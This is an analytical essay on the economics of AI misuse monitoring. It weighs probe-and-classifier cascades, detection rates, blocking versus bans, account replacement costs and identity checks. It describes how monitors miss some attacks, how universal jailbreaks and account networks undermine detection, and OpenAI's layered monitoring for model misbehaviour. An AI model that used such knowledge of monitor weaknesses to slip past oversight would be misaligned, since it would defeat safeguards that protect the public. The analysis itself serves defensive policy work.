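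Suppose, using invented dollar amounts and detection rates, that a provider spends $100 million a year on serving users, and a cascade that costs $1 million catches 90% of violations. Sending every output to the second stage, instead of 5.5%, would raise the cost to about $18 million and detection to 92%. The first $1 million works out to about $11,000 per percentage point of detection, and the next $17 million to $8.5 million per point. The extra spending could still be worthwhile for weapons of mass destruction, but it would be hard to justify for spam.

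### When more compute raises the error rate

In that example, the extra compute at least improves detection somewhat. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that adding compute can eventually do harm. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with language models given written instructions to classify the same prompts. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

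The cascade uses the probe's score alone when it is very low or very high, and sends the prompt to a language model when the score falls in between. With Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. If the prompts were of similar length, the cascade sent roughly one in fifty to Flash.

As the researchers passed more cases to the language model, the error rate fell to a minimum and then rose. It probably rose because the probe was usually right when its score was extreme, so sending those cases to the language model replaced a good verdict with a slightly worse one, at a higher cost. Past the minimum, the slope p′(m) is zero or negative, and no estimate of the harm from misuse could justify the extra spending.

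The study's error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the exact minimum is uncertain. The error rate is also a weighted average that counts false positives on ordinary traffic most heavily, and different weights could move the minimum. Still, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than Flash as the second stage. On its own, Pro wrongly flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash but missed more attacks, so greater leniency may explain part of the difference.

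Better probe design reduced errors more than a larger model did. In typical training runs, the simplest probe had an error rate of 6.4% and the best design had 2.5%, with almost the same running cost. On one set of attacks, a standard probe missed 88%, while the researchers' chosen probe missed 3%. More demanding training data also closed most of that gap, but made training 22 times as expensive.

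Alfano and colleagues also found that a probe outperformed a much larger monitor. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless sessions, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe had the advantage of training on more than a million passages labelled under the same policy, but a provider can train its own probe this way too.

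### Why OpenAI spends more at launch

A probe and an occasional second opinion use about 1% of compute, but OpenAI has spent up to 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning. OpenAI explains that it often releases a new model with stricter policies and uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them carefully. It then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in production.

Heavy monitoring at launch seems reasonable, because the provider doesn't yet know how people will misuse the new model and has few examples with which to train a classifier that needs little compute. A reasoning monitor can work from the written policy alone, and its verdicts can become training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the verdicts of a classifier built from the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, and language models labelled all the training data for Alfano and colleagues' probe.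 Heavy monitoring at launch can therefore also reduce the compute needed for monitoring later. A provider that has enough examples but keeps monitoring as heavily as it did at launch is probably wasting compute.

The two companies' figures also cover different jobs. Anthropic's 1% covers a defence against one group of weapons, while Safety Reasoner handles subjects from biology to self-harm and checks images and video as well as text. If a provider ran ten cascades like Anthropic's, one for each type of violation, and each passed on a different 5.5% of traffic, the total would be about 10% of serving compute, even though the probes themselves use almost no compute.

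Providers and journalists published more figures later in 2026, but most of them measure something else.

| Figure | Percentage of what | What the compute does |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7%, first Constitutional Classifiers | Compute to serve the model | Checks for weapons-related misuse |
| About 1%, production system | Compute to serve Claude Opus 4.0 | Checks for weapons-related misuse |
| Up to 16%, OpenAI | Total compute, in some launches | Safety reasoning |
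| About 20%, OpenAI, August 2026 | Inference compute under monitoring | Checks for misbehaviour by models |
| About 6%, Anthropic, July 2026 | Research and development compute | Safety work of all kinds |

The 20% comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that time the monitoring covered training runs and tests in which advanced models used tools, as well as all tool use by the forthcoming Astra model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson described the 20% as an internal research cost, so it doesn't measure what the company spends on policing its users. The article also reports that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so the 20% can't be converted into a share of all the company's compute.

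It does show that a cascade can be expensive even if it begins with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from probes through a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An agent that examines a long series of actions can use far more compute than a classifier that reads one exchange. If an investigation took 100 times as much compute as the activity it examined, and the system investigated 0.1% of activity, that layer alone would add 10%. (These figures are invented.)

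*“AI安全”的市场意义* (赵, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Barclays analysts applied the 20% figure to the whole industry. They estimated that monitoring would add $44 billion, or about 18%, to the industry's compute costs in 2027. The estimate assumes that developers will monitor all inference and that the cost per unit won't fall. The second assumption looks doubtful, given how quickly Anthropic reduced its own costs.

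Anthropic's 6% figure is further from a monitoring share. It is the company's estimate of how much of its AI research compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, so it leaves out the compute used to serve customers (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing by type of work, with monitoring as a separate category. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a provider could also use it to calculate its monitoring share directly.

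### Why a test score isn't the detection probability

A deterrence calculation requires the share of real violations that a provider detects. Developers usually publish recall, the share of known violations in a test set that a monitor catches. The two can differ a lot because recall depends on which violations the testers include. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of the attacks in one test set and 42% in another.

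Suppose that some real violations resemble the plain attack requests, of which the probe missed 8.6%, and the rest resemble the set on which it did worst. If 5% are the harder kind, the probe catches about 90% of all violations. If half are, it catches about 74%. These proportions are invented, and a provider can't easily learn the true ones because the violations it misses don't appear in its records.

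Recall also depends on which harmless exchanges are in the test. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested the guard model ShieldGemma at a 1% false positive rate. It caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests when the harmless ones were ordinary, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones sounded dangerous, because keeping false positives at 1% then required a much stricter threshold. Another guard model, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in every comparison. But a provider whose customers include many nurses or security engineers should expect its traffic to resemble the harder test.

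Zhang and colleagues measured self-assessment against another classifier, which makes mistakes of its own. If that classifier found 80% of real violations (an invented figure) and self-assessment caught 78% of those, self-assessment would catch about 62% of the total, plus any it found that the classifier had missed. Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. The probability of detecting those violations had been close to zero, regardless of how the older monitors scored in tests.

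Test attacks also go out of date. Alfano and colleagues replayed earlier attacks on Beam and estimated that their probe would reduce the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had adapted to Beam but not to the probe, so attackers who knew about the probe might succeed more often. Infrastructure bugs can also lower detection by opening a way past a classifier that works properly, as Cunningham and colleagues found during development. For all these reasons, a provider that uses its benchmark recall as p will probably overestimate how much it deters.

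### Detection per attempt and per account

A monitor that rarely catches a single violation may still catch most persistent offenders. If the detection probability per attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting an account at least once in n violations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per violation, a user who commits 100 independent violations has a 63% chance of being caught at least once.

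| Violations by one account | p = 1% per attempt | p = 2% per attempt | p = 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |

How much extra compute helps therefore depends on how many violations a user commits. Raising p, the probability of detecting each violation, from 1% to 2% adds one percentage point to the chance of catching a one-time offender, but 23 points for someone who commits 100 violations. Going from 5% to 6% adds less than one point for the same heavy offender, whom the provider would almost certainly catch anyway. If the aim is to find and ban persistent offenders, weak monitoring of everything may be enough. But innocent users also accumulate false positives, so a single flag is a poor reason for a ban.

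Independence often fails, because a monitor tends to miss the same kind of request repeatedly. Suppose the monitor catches 10% of attempts by one user in ten and none by the other nine, whose requests it doesn't recognise. The average is still 1% per attempt. After 100 violations each, the provider has caught nearly all of the first group and none of the second, so it has detected 10% of the accounts instead of 63%. Variation between users always lowers per-account detection for a given average, because extra attempts add little to the chance of detecting users the monitor already catches easily.

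Adding a different kind of monitor can catch more accounts than improving the existing one, even if the new monitor's recall is low. In the example, making the monitor ten times as accurate on the first group would catch almost no additional accounts. Adding a second monitor that caught just 1% of attempts by the other nine users would raise per-account detection to about 67%.

A universal jailbreak, Anthropic's term for a strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous subject, is an extreme failure of independence. Someone who has one can ask many questions with little more risk than asking the first. No red-teamer in Anthropic's reward programme found a universal jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the production system. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort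 and automated tools.

Repeated violations can also make detection easier if a monitor reads the account's history, because each new attempt adds evidence. Reading the history takes more compute, so a provider would probably reserve such a monitor for accounts that one using less compute has already found suspicious.

The studies also measure detection in different units. Alfano and colleagues count passages within a session, Cunningham and colleagues count exchanges, and Zhang and colleagues count conversations. A single attempt may contain several harmful passages, each of which gives the monitor another chance to detect the attempt, so the detection rate per passage isn't the rate per attempt.

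Detection over the life of an account does little to stop a user who needs only one answer. Monitoring that would catch 63% of heavy offenders catches only 1% of people who ask a single dangerous question. To stop these people, a provider needs a high probability of detecting each attempt, and must do so before the answer reaches the user.

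## Stopping a response and punishing a user

Detection can reduce harm through blocking, deterrence or incapacitation, and only blocking requires a quick verdict. A ban that comes days after a user asks for help with a scam still removes the scammer, and the prospect of a ban may still deter other users, but the scammer already has the response.

Providers handle blocking a response separately from banning a user. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it stops Claude from responding at all. It also investigates patterns of violations and may then take action against the user's account.

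### When to prevent and when to punish

States face the same choice. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when enforcement happens, and who enforces. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) follows the same outline and distinguishes three stages of enforcement. The state can prevent an act, punish it whether or not it causes harm, or punish it only if it causes harm. The best choice depends mainly on what the state knows, how well sanctions work, and what each method costs.

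A state that knows little about an act in advance should usually intervene later. Shavell suggests that a state that can't tell which gun owners will threaten someone may do better to punish those who brandish a gun than to stop everyone from carrying one. Similarly, a provider should block the kinds of request it can confidently call harmful. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* puts ransomware development in this group because it is almost always malicious and has little or no legitimate defensive use. But a polite email asking for payment could come from a fraudster or an accountant, so the provider may need to see more of the account's behaviour first.

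Prevention is more attractive when sanctions are weak. In Shavell's example, the state fences a reservoir because its polluters are hard to catch. Prevention also makes more sense when offenders can't afford a large fine. A provider is in much the same position if banned users can easily replace their accounts.

Either prevention or punishment can be the less expensive method. Fencing a reservoir costs less than having police patrol it, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive. A guard model that checks each response as the served model writes it is similar to an officer in every car, but Anthropic's probe-based system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to serve a response. Monitors that use so little compute make prevention practical in cases where a police force would have to rely on punishment.

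### The user's choice when the provider blocks

In the basic enforcement model, an offender keeps the gain g even if the enforcer detects the violation. Blocking takes that gain away. A user who makes one attempt gets g with probability 1 − p, and otherwise gets nothing and suffers the sanction s. The attempt pays if

(1 − p) × g > p × s

or, rearranged,

g > s × p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the threshold gain, below which an attempt isn't worth making. With a $1 sanction, the threshold is $4 at a detection probability of 80%, $99 at 99% and $999 at 99.9%. Without blocking, a $1 sanction could never deter anyone who stood to gain more than $1. When the monitor is very good, even the few minutes a user loses on a blocked request may be enough to deter them.

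The threshold rises quickly because p/(1 − p) is the number of failures a user should expect for each success. The served model's own refusals have a similar effect. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of disallowed requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. If each request were an independent draw, a user should expect about 1.4 failures per success with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 11 with GPT-6 Astra.

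Now return to the invented example of 10,000 people who could each misuse a model once, with gains spread evenly between $0 and $100 and $500 of harm per misuse. Suppose the provider blocks every violation it detects but imposes no sanction. Everyone tries, since trying costs nothing, and a share 1 − p succeeds. The total cost, in millions of dollars, is

5 × (1 − p) + m

This is the same formula as for a $100 penalty without blocking, so the best budget is again $1.61 million, with 80% detection and $1 million of remaining harm. The penalty deters 8,000 of the 10,000 people from asking, whereas with blocking they all ask and 8,000 receive no response.

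The match depends on the penalty equaling the largest gain. If gains ran up to $1,000 instead, the $100 penalty would deter so few users that the best budget for deterrence would be zero. The best budget for blocking would still be $1.61 million, because a block works equally well on users with small and large gains.

Combining the two is better still. If the provider blocks and also imposes a penalty s, the total cost becomes

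5 × (1 − p × (100 + s)/100) + m

until nobody is left to deter. In this example, blocking is therefore worth exactly as much as adding $100 to the penalty. A $20 penalty was too weak to justify any monitoring on its own. Added to blocking, it deters everyone at 83% detection and cuts the total cost from $2.61 million to $1.79 million.

### What retries do to the result

These figures assume that each person tries once, but a chatbot user can usually try again within seconds. At 80% detection, someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If all 10,000 people did this, about 8,900 would succeed, and the remaining harm would rise from $1 million to about $4.5 million.

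The threshold gain stays the same for a user who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. At 80% detection, they fail four times on average before succeeding, so a $1 cost per failure adds up to $4. But everyone whose gain exceeds the threshold now succeeds eventually, so blocking prevents harm only by making success more expensive.

| Attempts per person | Cost of each blocked attempt | Best budget | Detection per attempt | People who succeed | Harm plus budget |
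|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $0 | $1.61m | 80% | 2,000 | $2.61m |
| One | $1 | $1.62m | 80% | 1,900 | $2.57m |
| One | $20 | $1.79m | 83% | 0 | $1.79m |
| Unlimited | $0 | $0 | 0% | 10,000 | $5.00m |
| Unlimited | $1 | $4.62m | 99% | 0 | $4.62m |
| Unlimited | $20 | $1.79m | 83% | 0 | $1.79m |

If users can make unlimited attempts at $1 each, a moderate monitoring budget is worse than none. Spending $2 million raises detection to 86%, but users still expect only about six failures per success. That deters about 640 people and averts about $320,000 of harm. Monitoring doesn't pay for itself until the budget exceeds roughly $4.5 million, when the expected number of failures is rising very fast. A provider that can't penalize failed attempts therefore needs either a very good monitor or a limit on retries.

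One user's attempts are rarely independent, though. If a given user's attempts all had the same result, only 20% of users would ever succeed, so the share who succeed within ten attempts is presumably between 20% and 89%.

A provider can also limit the number of attempts. If it banned users after their third blocked request, and they didn't come back, the chance of success at 80% detection would fall from 89% to 49%. Such a ban punishes people for violations that caused no harm. *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (Shavell, 1990) defends this practice in criminal law because it raises the probability of a sanction more cheaply than prosecuting a larger share of those who do cause harm. A provider would spend even less, because its guard model has already found the attempt.

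Punishing attempts also allows milder penalties. In an example from Shavell, an act brings the offender $50 and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A penalty imposed only after harm would have to be $500 to deter the act, while a penalty imposed every time for the act itself could be as low as $50. This matters because most providers can take little from a user.

Honest users retry too, and a nurse who rephrases a blocked question shouldn't lose her account for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a useful compromise. The company's cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but users can easily retry a prompt on a less capable model, where they may still get an answer but not the most dangerous one.

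### When one success is enough for many people

A successful attempt may also be reusable, because a user can copy a dangerous answer or reuse a universal jailbreak. In the extreme case, one success by any of the 10,000 people would be enough for all of them. Even with 99.9% detection and a single attempt each, about ten would succeed, and the chance that nobody did would be less than one in 20,000. The average detection probability would then be a poor measure of the harm.

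In such cases, finding and fixing the weakness becomes more valuable than punishing the person who used it. Anthropic uses real-time classifiers to block dangerous responses, and more powerful offline classifiers to look for possible jailbreaks afterwards. *Risky Business*, a biosecurity commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes OpenAI watching social media for signs of new weaknesses so that it can patch them quickly. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That compute doesn't count towards the monitoring share, but it may improve detection more than the same amount used on guard models.

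### Removing people the provider can't deter

Deterrence can require a high detection probability, but incapacitation has some value at any probability. *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) gives an example in which people live for two periods and can commit one crime in each. A crime brings the offender 10 and causes harm of 100. A period in prison imposes a disutility of 20 on the prisoner and costs the state 5. Deterring everyone requires a 50% detection probability, while deterring only the young, who can face a longer sentence, requires 20%.

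At 10% detection, nobody is deterred, but imprisoning a young offender for both periods prevents a second crime, which saves society 90 at a cost of 50. Shavell then supposes that enforcement costs 1 at 10% detection, 88 at 20% and 179 at 50%. Total social costs are then 177, 178 and 179, compared with 180 for no enforcement. The best policy is therefore 10% detection, which deters nobody and imprisons the few offenders who are caught, even though 50% detection would deter everyone.

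Incapacitation is most useful when penalties are limited. *Deterrence and Incapacitation*, another theoretical paper on imprisonment, finds that if the state can fine offenders without regard to their wealth, the best prison term is zero, because the fine already deters every crime worth preventing. AI providers are far from having that power. A ban is also much cheaper to maintain than a prison cell, which strengthens the case for banning people who aren't deterred by the threat of a ban.

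A ban is less effective than prison at preventing further offenses, however, because the user may return under another account. Another offender may also take their place. Shavell notes Isaac Ehrlich's example that if people still want stolen cars, new thieves may replace the ones in prison. Banning one scammer may likewise leave more victims for the others.

### Live blocking or delayed review

A provider can check a response before or after the user receives it. OpenAI does both for images. One monitor examines the finished image before the user sees it, and the company also has offline monitoring.

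Delayed review spares users a wait. It should also be cheaper, because the provider can use chips that would otherwise be idle at night and can read a whole conversation once instead of checking it again after every turn. But once a user has read the response, the provider can only warn, restrict or ban them.

The saving from delayed review is worth it only if users face a large penalty. Suppose that in the 10,000-person example, delayed review costs half as much as live blocking for the same detection probability, and each person tries once. With a $20 penalty, the total cost is $4.85 million under the best delayed system and $1.79 million under live blocking. With a $200 penalty, delayed review deters everyone for $0.35 million, and live blocking does so for $0.41 million.

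Suppose a user wants a single answer that would help them build a weapon. The answer is worth $100,000 to them, and a ban would cost them $20 (both figures are invented). Delayed review with 99% detection gives an expected sanction of $19.80, which won't stop them. Live blocking with 99% detection won't deter them either, because it deters only users who would gain less than $1,980, but it stops 99 attempts in 100. With ten independent attempts, the user would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, so the provider also needs to act on the first few blocks.

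One answer is rarely enough to cause severe harm, though. OpenAI designed its GPT-5.6 safeguards on the view that an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, and that the company can intervene at each one. If a project needed four separate answers and the provider blocked 80% of requests, a user would succeed 0.16% of the time with one attempt at each answer and 63% of the time with ten. A project that takes weeks also gives the provider time to find the user through delayed review before the last step.

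A fraud operation that runs for months is close to the opposite case. No single message matters much, and many look like ordinary business correspondence, so a live monitor has little evidence of fraud. OpenAI has separate automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Acting a day late does little harm if the operation would otherwise continue for months.

Suppose a fraudster causes $500 of harm a day for 180 days, or $90,000 in all, and delayed review has a 10% chance of detecting the account each day. Detection takes ten days on average, so a permanent ban would limit the harm to about $5,000. If the fraudster instead returns five days after each ban, they are active for ten days in every fifteen and cause about $60,000 of harm. More generally, with a daily detection probability q and D days of absence after each ban, the share of time they are active is

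1/(1 + q × D)

Raising q to 50% would cut that share from 67% to 29% and reduce the harm to about $26,000. Here extra compute reduces harm by shortening the time before each ban, but earlier bans don't help if the fraudster can return at once. In that case, a provider can make each return more expensive, or restrict suspicious accounts before it has enough evidence for a ban. For accounts that it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitors more context to read.

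## The account ban as a penalty

Someone who loses an account can go without it or replace it, and will presumably do whichever costs less. They may also lose things that a new account wouldn't bring back, such as an unused subscription payment or a conversation history. The sanction is therefore

s = min(v, c) + f

where v is the value of the lost access, c is the replacement cost, and f is whatever the user forfeits either way.

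The value v includes only what the user can't get elsewhere. If one chatbot is worth $300 a year to someone and a rival would be worth $280 (invented figures), a year without the first costs them $20 plus the trouble of switching.

How heavy a penalty a ban is also depends on how much the user still wants to do with the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably a consultant, who built a surveillance platform with Claude for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help, but the platform runs on local models and no longer depended on Claude. A ban at the start of the project would have been a much heavier penalty for the user.

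### Three users

The sanction varies enormously between users, as these invented figures show.

| User | Value of lost access (v) | Replacement cost (c) | Forfeited (f) | Sanction (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free user with a new email address | $100 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Professional with years of work in one account | $2,000 | $50 | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| Company whose whole organisation loses access | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $320,000 |

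A ban costs the free user $2 however useful the chatbot is, because a new account restores everything. Doubling the quality of the free service therefore wouldn't make a ban deter this user any more.

The professional could also open a new account cheaply, so most of the loss is the history. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, although it may restrict exports depending on the violation. If exporting saved four-fifths of the history's value, the sanction would fall from $1,050 to $250. That would weaken deterrence, but the tradeoff seems reasonable because exporting also limits the harm to users banned by mistake.

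The company can't easily open a new account as someone else, since it has contracts, a legal identity and customers who know its name. It therefore loses the full value of access, including the cost of rebuilding its product on another model.

Bans thus do the most harm to users with a long record of legitimate use and the least to people who opened an account only to break the rules. The gap widens when innocent users obey a ban and violators don't. An innocent free user who accepts that a ban forbids them to return loses $100, fifty times the $2 lost by a violator who ignores it.

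### Offenders with little to lose

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" when they can't pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this weakens their incentive to avoid causing harm. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They therefore take part in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do, or none if their assets are low enough.

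The free user's $2 limits the expected sanction in the same way, however much the provider spends on detection.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish offenders who can't pay from "disappearing defendants", whom the authorities never catch. The distinction matters for a monitoring budget because more compute can help find a violator who would otherwise disappear, but it can't give a violator more to lose. (Blocking is a partial exception, since even a tiny sanction can deter people if the monitor stops nearly every attempt.)

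Businesses that build products on a provider's model may take too little care in screening their users. As an invented example, suppose that $1,000 of screening would cut the chance of a serious misuse from 10% to 2%, the misuse would cause $50,000 of harm, and a ban would cost the business $12,000. Screening would avert $4,000 of expected harm, well above its cost. But even if the provider detects every misuse and always responds with a ban, screening would save the business only $960 in expected losses, so the business wouldn't spend the $1,000.

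The provider could instead promise not to ban businesses that screen properly. Screening would then remove the whole 10% risk of a ban. Removing that risk is worth $1,200 to the business, which is more than screening costs. Shavell finds the same effect in law. Under a negligence rule, people who take proper care escape liability, which keeps some people careful even though they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause.

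### The price of a new account

The best evidence on what it costs to replace a banned account comes from the grey market in fake accounts. Many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number, and vendors sell these confirmations. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the prices of these confirmations daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

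The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of a verification in the year to July 2025 as $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

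Buyers don't always get a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. At 26 cents an attempt, a 21% success rate raises the price of a working account to about $1.24, which is still trivial.

These prices are for social media and commercial platforms, so they are only a rough guide to AI accounts. They also exclude the buyer's time, any subscription fee, and the chance that the provider recognises a returning user and bans them again. For one person replacing one account, the inconvenience of getting a new one probably matters more than the price. A large operation can spread its effort over thousands of accounts, so its cost per account is likely to be closer to the market price.

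A platform's design seems to affect the price too. Verifications averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, about ten times the price for Instagram. The researchers also found that prices rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram in the month before a national election, based on 61 elections. They attribute this to demand from influence operations, which need local phone numbers on these apps because other users can see the numbers.

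The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Such rules could make bans a stronger penalty, but only slightly, since Japan's price is about 19 times the American one and still less than $5. They may discourage someone who needs 10,000 accounts, but they will do little to deter someone who needs one.

### Returning users and account networks

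Anthropic's report on misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 shows that a ban can have little effect on a determined operator. In May 2026, the company banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, but the operator regained access "within days". One request was for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

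Anthropic's classifiers had blocked the original grant requests, but it later found Claude giving editorial help with the research.

Some operators have so many accounts that losing one hardly interrupts them. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false news stories. The largest account networks in the report belong to Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses of illicit distillation, the secret, large-scale use of Claude's responses to train their own models.

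| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | One day, at the peak | About 860 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | About 56 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | Ten days | About 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 270 |

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. If each banned account cost $5 to replace, an invented figure that is higher than any of the national averages above, replacing the first pool would cost about $25,000. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July, so the penalty would be about a sixtieth of a cent per exchange.

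These cases show that banning accounts one at a time is a weak penalty for a well-funded organisation. We can't use them to estimate how often banned users return, because Anthropic chose notable cases, and an operator who gave up after one ban would be much less likely to be among them.

Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all of the organisation's accounts together. Safeguards on the responses may also work better than bans against such users. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity abilities from Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards degraded its results, although it then turned to models it thought were less protected.

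### Making a ban cost more

A provider can increase the sanction by raising any of its three parts. Identity checks raise the replacement cost, because a person can't replace a passport as easily as an email address. If a check raised the free user's replacement cost from $2 to $500, the sanction would rise to $100, the value of the lost access. A stricter check wouldn't increase the sanction further, because the user would already rather go without the account than replace it.

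Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users from having to verify, but a violator can use each new account until it attracts suspicion.

Checking every user's identity would close that gap but greatly reduce privacy, since the provider could connect everyone's conversations to their legal names. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) compares AI monitoring with the American law that makes banks keep records of customers' identities and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. But conversations with a chatbot can expose intimate thoughts and relationships, so the paper suggests stronger protections, such as scanning only for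 signs of specified catastrophic risks and deleting the data after a fixed period. A provider could also have another company check each passport and report only whether its owner is already banned.

Identity checks shut out people who have no valid passport, or whose documents the provider doesn't accept, even if they would never have broken a rule. As an invented example, suppose 3% of users can't pass a check and each loses access worth $100 a year. Checking all ten million users of a chatbot would cost these people $30 million a year. Checking only the 10,000 who wanted advanced biology would cost $30,000, or $300,000 if those users valued access ten times as much. The case for identity checks is therefore much stronger for a few dangerous capabilities than for a whole service.

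A $200 deposit that users lose if the provider bans them adds $200 to the sanction. At 5% interest, it costs an honest user $10 a year. However, it would exclude people who don't have $200. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analyses a similar policy, in which people must own a certain amount before they can take part in a risky activity. This keeps out people who have too little to lose, but also some whose benefit would exceed the harm they would be expected to cause. The best requirement is therefore always lower than the possible harm.

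In Shavell's model, the requirement doesn't make those who take part any more careful, because the courts can already take whatever they own. AI providers rarely have that power, so a deposit also gives the users who pay it something to lose. But a provider that kept the deposits would profit from banning people, so the money should probably go to someone else.

Providers can also make a banned user lose more by telling one another about offenders. De Mello Barreto points out that banned users can move to other models, and recommends central reporting to warn other developers. Some companies already share such information informally. Anthropic found an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform.

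In the earlier example of two rival chatbots, a ban by both companies would raise the value of the lost access from $20 to at least $300. But if the user could return to either company for $2, the sanction would still be only a few dollars. Sharing information therefore adds little to the sanction unless the companies can recognise the person. When they can, an innocent user banned by one company could be banned by the others too. De Mello Barreto also warns that if the law requires companies to report the misuse they find, some may choose not to look for it. No agreement between providers would cover open-weight models that users run themselves.

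### Verified access to dangerous biology

Biology is probably the best candidate for strict identity checks, because the potential harm is so large and guard models often can't tell what a user intends. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, since it targets help that would let novices make known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

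Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, sets out a detailed version of this idea. The developer would remove sensitive biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate model trained on it. Users of the separate model would have to submit a passport and might pay five times the normal price, partly to cover monitoring. Several different monitors would check each query, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. The developer would permanently ban anyone caught seeking help with bioterrorism and refer them to the FBI.

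Redwood assumes that a would-be terrorist needs many answers, so the monitors don't have to be very good. Suppose reviewers can examine only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and this catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Someone who needs 100 answers then has a 99.4% chance of being caught before finishing (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

This result depends on the passport check. If users could freely replace banned accounts, a ban would only interrupt the project. A terrorist making 100 queries would expect the reviewers to catch about five of them, and at $2 per account, the five bans would cost $10. With the passport check, the first detection ends the project and may lead to an arrest. The same monitoring compute therefore achieves far more when the provider knows who its users are.

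The arithmetic has limits, some of which Redwood acknowledges. If ten answers were enough, the chance of catching the user would be only 40%. If 200 groups tried independently, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one obtained all 100 answers. Redwood therefore suggests that a developer with more than three open FBI investigations should shut the service down or greatly improve its monitoring. The 99.4% figure also depends on the queries being independent, which is probably too optimistic.

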